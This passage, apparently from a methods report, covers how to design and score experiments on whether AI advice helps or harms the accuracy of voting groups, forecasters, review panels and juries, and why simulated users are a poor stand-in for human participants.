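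Resampling the same people does not create new evidence. *AI-augmented predictions* used 10,000 resamples and put the good assistant's group error at 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.53. Without the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.11, so an interval that narrow cannot have allowed for the choice of questions. The developer should therefore resample the questions as well as the people.

Results by group size are essential, because the same advice can help a group of three and harm a group of 25. According to *Odds Law* (2026), as a group voting between two options gets very large, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The developer can therefore estimate how often an electorate would be wrong by calculating the share of questions on which fewer than half of an arm's participants were right.

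The developer should also report results separately for questions on which the AI was wrong, for instance those it missed by more than the usual monthly change. With 60 such questions, the experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 0.36, so fewer would be of little use. Researchers can create such questions when the answers are already known. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes inserting plausible false information into an AI's replies and checking whether it turned up in users' finished work. Researchers need to explain the planted errors to participants afterwards, and these errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

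A test in which the AI is wrong more often than in real use can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose that withholding the AI's number lowers the group's error by 0.5 when the AI is wrong and raises it by 0.2 when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong on half of the test questions, withholding appears to lower the average error by 0.15. But if the AI is wrong on only a fifth of the questions people ask in real use, withholding raises the average error by 0.06. Testers should therefore weight the results for each kind of question by how often it occurs in use.

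Questions on which people share a bias are just as necessary, because advice can help most with those. A separate pilot can find them. Before their experiments, Jones and colleagues gave 90 students 30 questions with two possible answers each, and the share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across the questions. A large group would almost certainly vote for the wrong answer to the question that only 19% got right. For forecasts, the pilot could use past figures to find the kinds of quantity that people usually overestimate or underestimate. The pilot participants should not take part in the main experiment, because questions on which they happened to do badly would make the no-AI arm look less accurate than it is.

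### When groups must talk

Resampling cannot imitate a group whose members hold different facts and must share them. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied 138 groups of three choosing the best of three job candidates. Each member had some private information, and the right choice was clear only when they combined it. An AI that didn't know the right candidate summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the AI and 32.6% of those without it.

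This is encouraging, since the AI improved the discussion without supplying an answer. But a group counted as right only if it was unanimous, and the AI made unanimity much more common. Some of the gain may therefore have come from winning over the last dissenter in groups that already had a correct majority. Scoring the majority's choice as well would show whether it did.

Groups were equally accurate whether the AI wrote to members privately or to the whole group (26 of 46 were right in each case), but participants rated the shared version as more usable.

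Testing discussion groups requires many participants. The 414 participants provided only 138 group judgments, all on one hiring puzzle. To detect a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% with 80% power, researchers would need about 390 groups of three, or nearly 1,200 people, in each arm. They would also need several different puzzles. A developer should therefore use resampling for votes, forecasts and separate reviews, and reserve real groups for juries and committees, where discussion is part of the decision.

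### What can serve as the truth

The other settings need different sources of truth.

| Setting | Source of truth | What it leaves unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | The published outcome | Whether the reasoning was good |
| Peer review | Errors that researchers planted in papers | Originality, importance and the verdict |
| Jury trials | Staged events whose facts the researchers know | Whether the evidence met the legal standard |
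| Ballot questions | The measured effect of a similar policy elsewhere | Whether the effect is worth having |

For peer review, the group's score is the number of different planted errors the panel finds, with a separate count of complaints about faults that aren't there. The planted errors should include some that the AI misses, because otherwise the panel could find them all by copying the AI's list.

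A mock trial could use a staged burglary in which the researchers know who left the fingerprint. The jurors should say whether the print is the defendant's and whether they would convict. Only the first question has a known answer, because acquitting a guilty defendant may be the correct verdict if the evidence is weak.

For a factual ballot question, participants could judge a road toll that another town introduced years ago, using a description that leaves out names. The researchers should check that the AI doesn't recognise the town, because if it does, it could recall the result instead of judging the proposal.

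Experiments can't score a vote on values this way. If one voter wants lower taxes and another wants better schools, neither is wrong, so there is no individual error, group error or error correlation to measure. Researchers can still check whether voters understand the parties' positions, whether they would make the same choice a week later, and whether the assistant shifts the vote totals. They can also measure whether voters come to agree more, though this isn't necessarily harmful, since voters may have learned the same true fact.

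A measure of similarity would also miss some kinds of influence, because an electorate could move in one direction while its members remained as different from one another as before. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to an AI about a dilemma temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The advice they wrote afterwards borrowed words and ideas from their own AI's replies, yet the researchers detected no convergence between participants.

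### Simulated users

A developer could run all six arms with AI models playing the users, which costs far less than recruiting people. Simulated people reproduce some group behaviour. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023) found that simulated partisans' estimates improved after they saw other estimates, much as human groups' did. But the result depended on whether the models reasoned step by step, and the amount of detail in their assigned personalities affected how partisan they were.

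The evidence for using language models in place of people is worse for advice taking. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the matter up. People relied on confidently worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on hesitant ones 6% to 15%. One small model never relied on the AI, while another usually did even when the answer was hesitant. The closest model's rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also predicted the differences between subject areas, such as law and mathematics, less well than assuming that there were none.

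Other comparisons found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too generous in their ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. That is a large error for a test that may need to detect a 5-point difference between arms.

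Wang and Hu tested fairly small models, and today's best ones may imitate people more closely. But imitating individuals better would not necessarily produce a realistic group, because simulated users that run on the same model share many errors before they receive any advice. In the simulated prediction markets described earlier, ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Such a group has little independence to lose, so testing a shared adviser on it would understate the harm.

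Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing the experiment. They can reveal an unclear question, a scoring error or an evidence-only assistant that gives away its forecast under pressure. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated website users, likewise recommends them for quick feedback on a pilot, but not as substitutes for human participants. After the human experiment, the developer could run simulated users through the same questions. If the arms rank in the same order by group error as they did with people, simulated users might be useful for screening small changes to the assistant.

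### Results that would favour each behaviour

A plain answer is the best default if groups given the AI's point estimate are at least as accurate as unaided groups, at the group sizes that occur in actual use. This is likely when the AI is about as accurate as the unaided group, or when people share a strong bias that the AI lacks. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to show that aided groups are as accurate, because with 300 questions and s = 1 the 95% interval extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate. The developer should decide before the test how much harm would be too small to matter.

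A range is better than a point estimate if it leads people to give the AI less weight when it is wrong but about the same weight when it is right. If people just adopt the midpoint, the range may still inform them, but it does not protect the group. Presenting evidence without a conclusion is better only if it produces a lower group error than the point estimate does. A lower error correlation is not enough, because people who ignored the evidence would also have less correlated errors.

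If asking users to judge first and then revise improves accuracy on most questions but does not reduce a shared bias, the assistant should suggest revising only where people have no known tendency to err in one direction. The developer must also consider whether the behaviour makes people who act alone less accurate. A behaviour that lowers group error by 0.1 but raises individual error by 0.3 would suit a forecasting team better than the general public.

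If combining at the end is more accurate than both the unaided group and the AI alone, any group with an organiser should use it. The analysts' arithmetic suggests that it often will be, provided the weighting is roughly right. But if the AI alone has the lowest group error in every size of group, including on questions where people share no bias, the group should adopt the AI's answer, and protecting its members' independence would make the group less accurate.
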